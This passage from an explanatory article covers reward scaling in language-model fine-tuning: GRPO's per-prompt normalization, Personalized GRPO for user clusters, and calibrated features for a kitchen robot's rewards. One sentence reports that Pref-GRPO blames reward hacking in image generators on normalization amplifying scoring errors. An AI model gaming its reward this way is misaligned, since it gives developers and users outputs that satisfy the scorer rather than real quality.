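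The scores have to be divided separately for each prompt. In one repeat of the experiment, Razin and colleagues divided all of a reward model's scores by a single number, based on the average spread within prompts, and variance was still related to training speed. Dividing every score by the same number leaves the scores just as small, relative to the rest, on the half of the prompts where they were shrunk.

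Even separate division doesn't help when all the answers in a group get the same score. Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer once in a thousand tries, and all its other answers score the same. More than 99 percent of its groups of eight won't contain an excellent answer, and the policy will learn nothing from those groups. The developer then needs a better starting policy or some other source of good answers.

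The division also can't separate real differences from errors. *Pref-GRPO* attributes reward hacking in image generators to this problem. Razin and colleagues raise a similar concern about multiplying all rewards by a large number, but report that doing so in preliminary tests didn't change their findings.

When the experiments with public reward models were repeated using GRPO, RM-Tulu-V2-8B lost its lead for Llama 3.2, and the gains from all four reward models lay between 0.274 and 0.290. For Pythia, the best reward model still produced almost twice the gain of the worst (0.131 compared with 0.067). GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards may reduce the effect of differences in spread, but the choice of reward model still matters.

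### Easily pleased users and demanding ones

People may differ widely in the rewards they give typical answers. Suppose easily pleased users give their answers an average reward of 0.8 and demanding users give theirs 0.3. If a developer pools equal numbers of answers from the two groups, the average is 0.55.

| Answer | Reward | Minus the pooled average | Minus the average for similar users |
|---|---|---|---|
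| Poor answer for an easily pleased user | 0.7 | +0.15 | −0.1 |
| Good answer for a demanding user | 0.5 | −0.05 | +0.2 |

With the pooled average, training encourages the poor answer and discourages the good one. If the policy can't tell which kind of user it is serving, it will drift toward what the easily pleased users like.

Personalized GRPO, which Wang and colleagues developed for users with different preferences, avoids this by comparing each reward with the past rewards of a cluster of similar users.

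Ordinary GRPO doesn't necessarily make the mistake in the table. In Wang and colleagues' setup, all the answers in a group are for the same user, so the group's average already reflects how demanding that user is. Personalized GRPO's more important change here is to the divisor. GRPO divides by the spread of each small group, whereas Personalized GRPO divides by the spread of all the cluster's past rewards, so larger differences lead to larger updates.

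The paper also correctly argues that with pass/fail rewards, GRPO learns more from users whose answers pass half the time than from users whose answers nearly always pass or nearly always fail. But Personalized GRPO gives the same advantages in the paper's example, because the standard deviation of a pass/fail reward depends only on the pass rate.

Wang and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model predict which film a user would watch next, and grouped the users by age, gender and occupation. The table compares Personalized GRPO with ordinary GRPO, with a version of GRPO that normalizes each cluster within the current batch, and with Variational Preference Learning, which infers each user's hidden preferences.

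| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best-served and worst-served clusters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Separate clusters within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Variational Preference Learning | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| Personalized GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

Personalized GRPO raised accuracy by almost 4 points but narrowed the gap between clusters by only about 1, which is modest evidence that it makes training fairer. The evidence is stronger in comparison with Variational Preference Learning, which had similar accuracy but twice the gap. In two writing tasks, a judge model preferred Personalized GRPO's texts to GRPO's in every cluster.

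The clusters seem to matter. Putting all users in one cluster gave lower rewards than using ten, and assigning users to clusters at random removed the gain over GRPO. A developer therefore needs to know which people have similar preferences before training starts.

Dividing by each cluster's spread also involves a value judgment. If one cluster's rewards vary ten times as much as another's, the division makes the two clusters count equally. This is fair if the first cluster merely uses more of the scale, but it removes a real difference if its members care ten times as much about getting a good answer rather than a bad one. Which of these is true can't be determined from the rewards alone.

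### When the stove is hot

Sometimes a person's priorities stay the same while the situation changes what those priorities require. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a robot that carries things around a kitchen. It can pass over a cold stove but should keep its distance from a hot one. The owner cares equally about safety in both cases, but distance from the stove matters more to safety when the stove is hot.

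The method separates the effect of the situation from the person's priorities. It first converts each measurement, such as distance from the stove, into a "calibrated feature" that takes the situation into account. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the weights represent the person's priorities.

Suppose the owner gives stove safety a weight of 2 and laptop safety a weight of 1, and the robot's arm is close to the stove but far from the laptop. With the stove off, both features are 1, so the reward is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. With the stove on, stove safety might fall to 0.2, which would lower the reward to 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 1 = 1.4. The reward is still absolute because it depends on the stove's heat but not on which other positions the robot could have taken.

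People's choices between whole positions depend on the weight multiplied by the feature, so a developer couldn't tell from those choices alone whether the heat had changed the feature or the owner's priorities. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues therefore ask about one feature at a time. They show a person two scenes and ask which one has the robot better respecting that feature, such as the distance from the stove. The person can also say that the two are equal.

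When people compare two scenes, the stove can be hot in one and cold in the other, so their answers put different situations on a common scale. Comparisons across prompts could do the same for a chatbot's reward model, but it is hard to judge a poem against a tax answer. The comparison is much easier when people are asked to judge only one feature.

The researchers tested the method with simulated people and a robot arm that carried a block, a cup or a utensil. They first used 100 questions to learn one calibrated feature, or 300 to learn three, and gave other methods the same number of questions. They then taught the robot new sets of priorities. Their method needed about a tenth as many comparisons as the others to reach the same accuracy, and with only 5 to 10 comparisons it was up to 15 percent more accurate. The advantage was smaller when all three features depended on the situation.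 Because learning the features takes so many questions, the method is most worthwhile when a developer can reuse them for many tasks or people.

Reusing calibrated features for other people has limits because people disagree about what a situation requires. In a study with 12 participants, the calibrated features matched people's wishes better than the original measurements did, and the ratings leveled off between 50 and 100 questions. But only six participants had roughly the same view of how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person. The other six described five different views.

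When trained on random questions about a continuous range of temperatures, the simulated robot also didn't fully learn the kitchen example's rule that distance from the stove is irrelevant when the stove is off. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest choosing the questions more carefully. Their method also needs features that people can name and a developer can measure, which is easier for a robot's distance from a stove than for the tact of a condolence letter.
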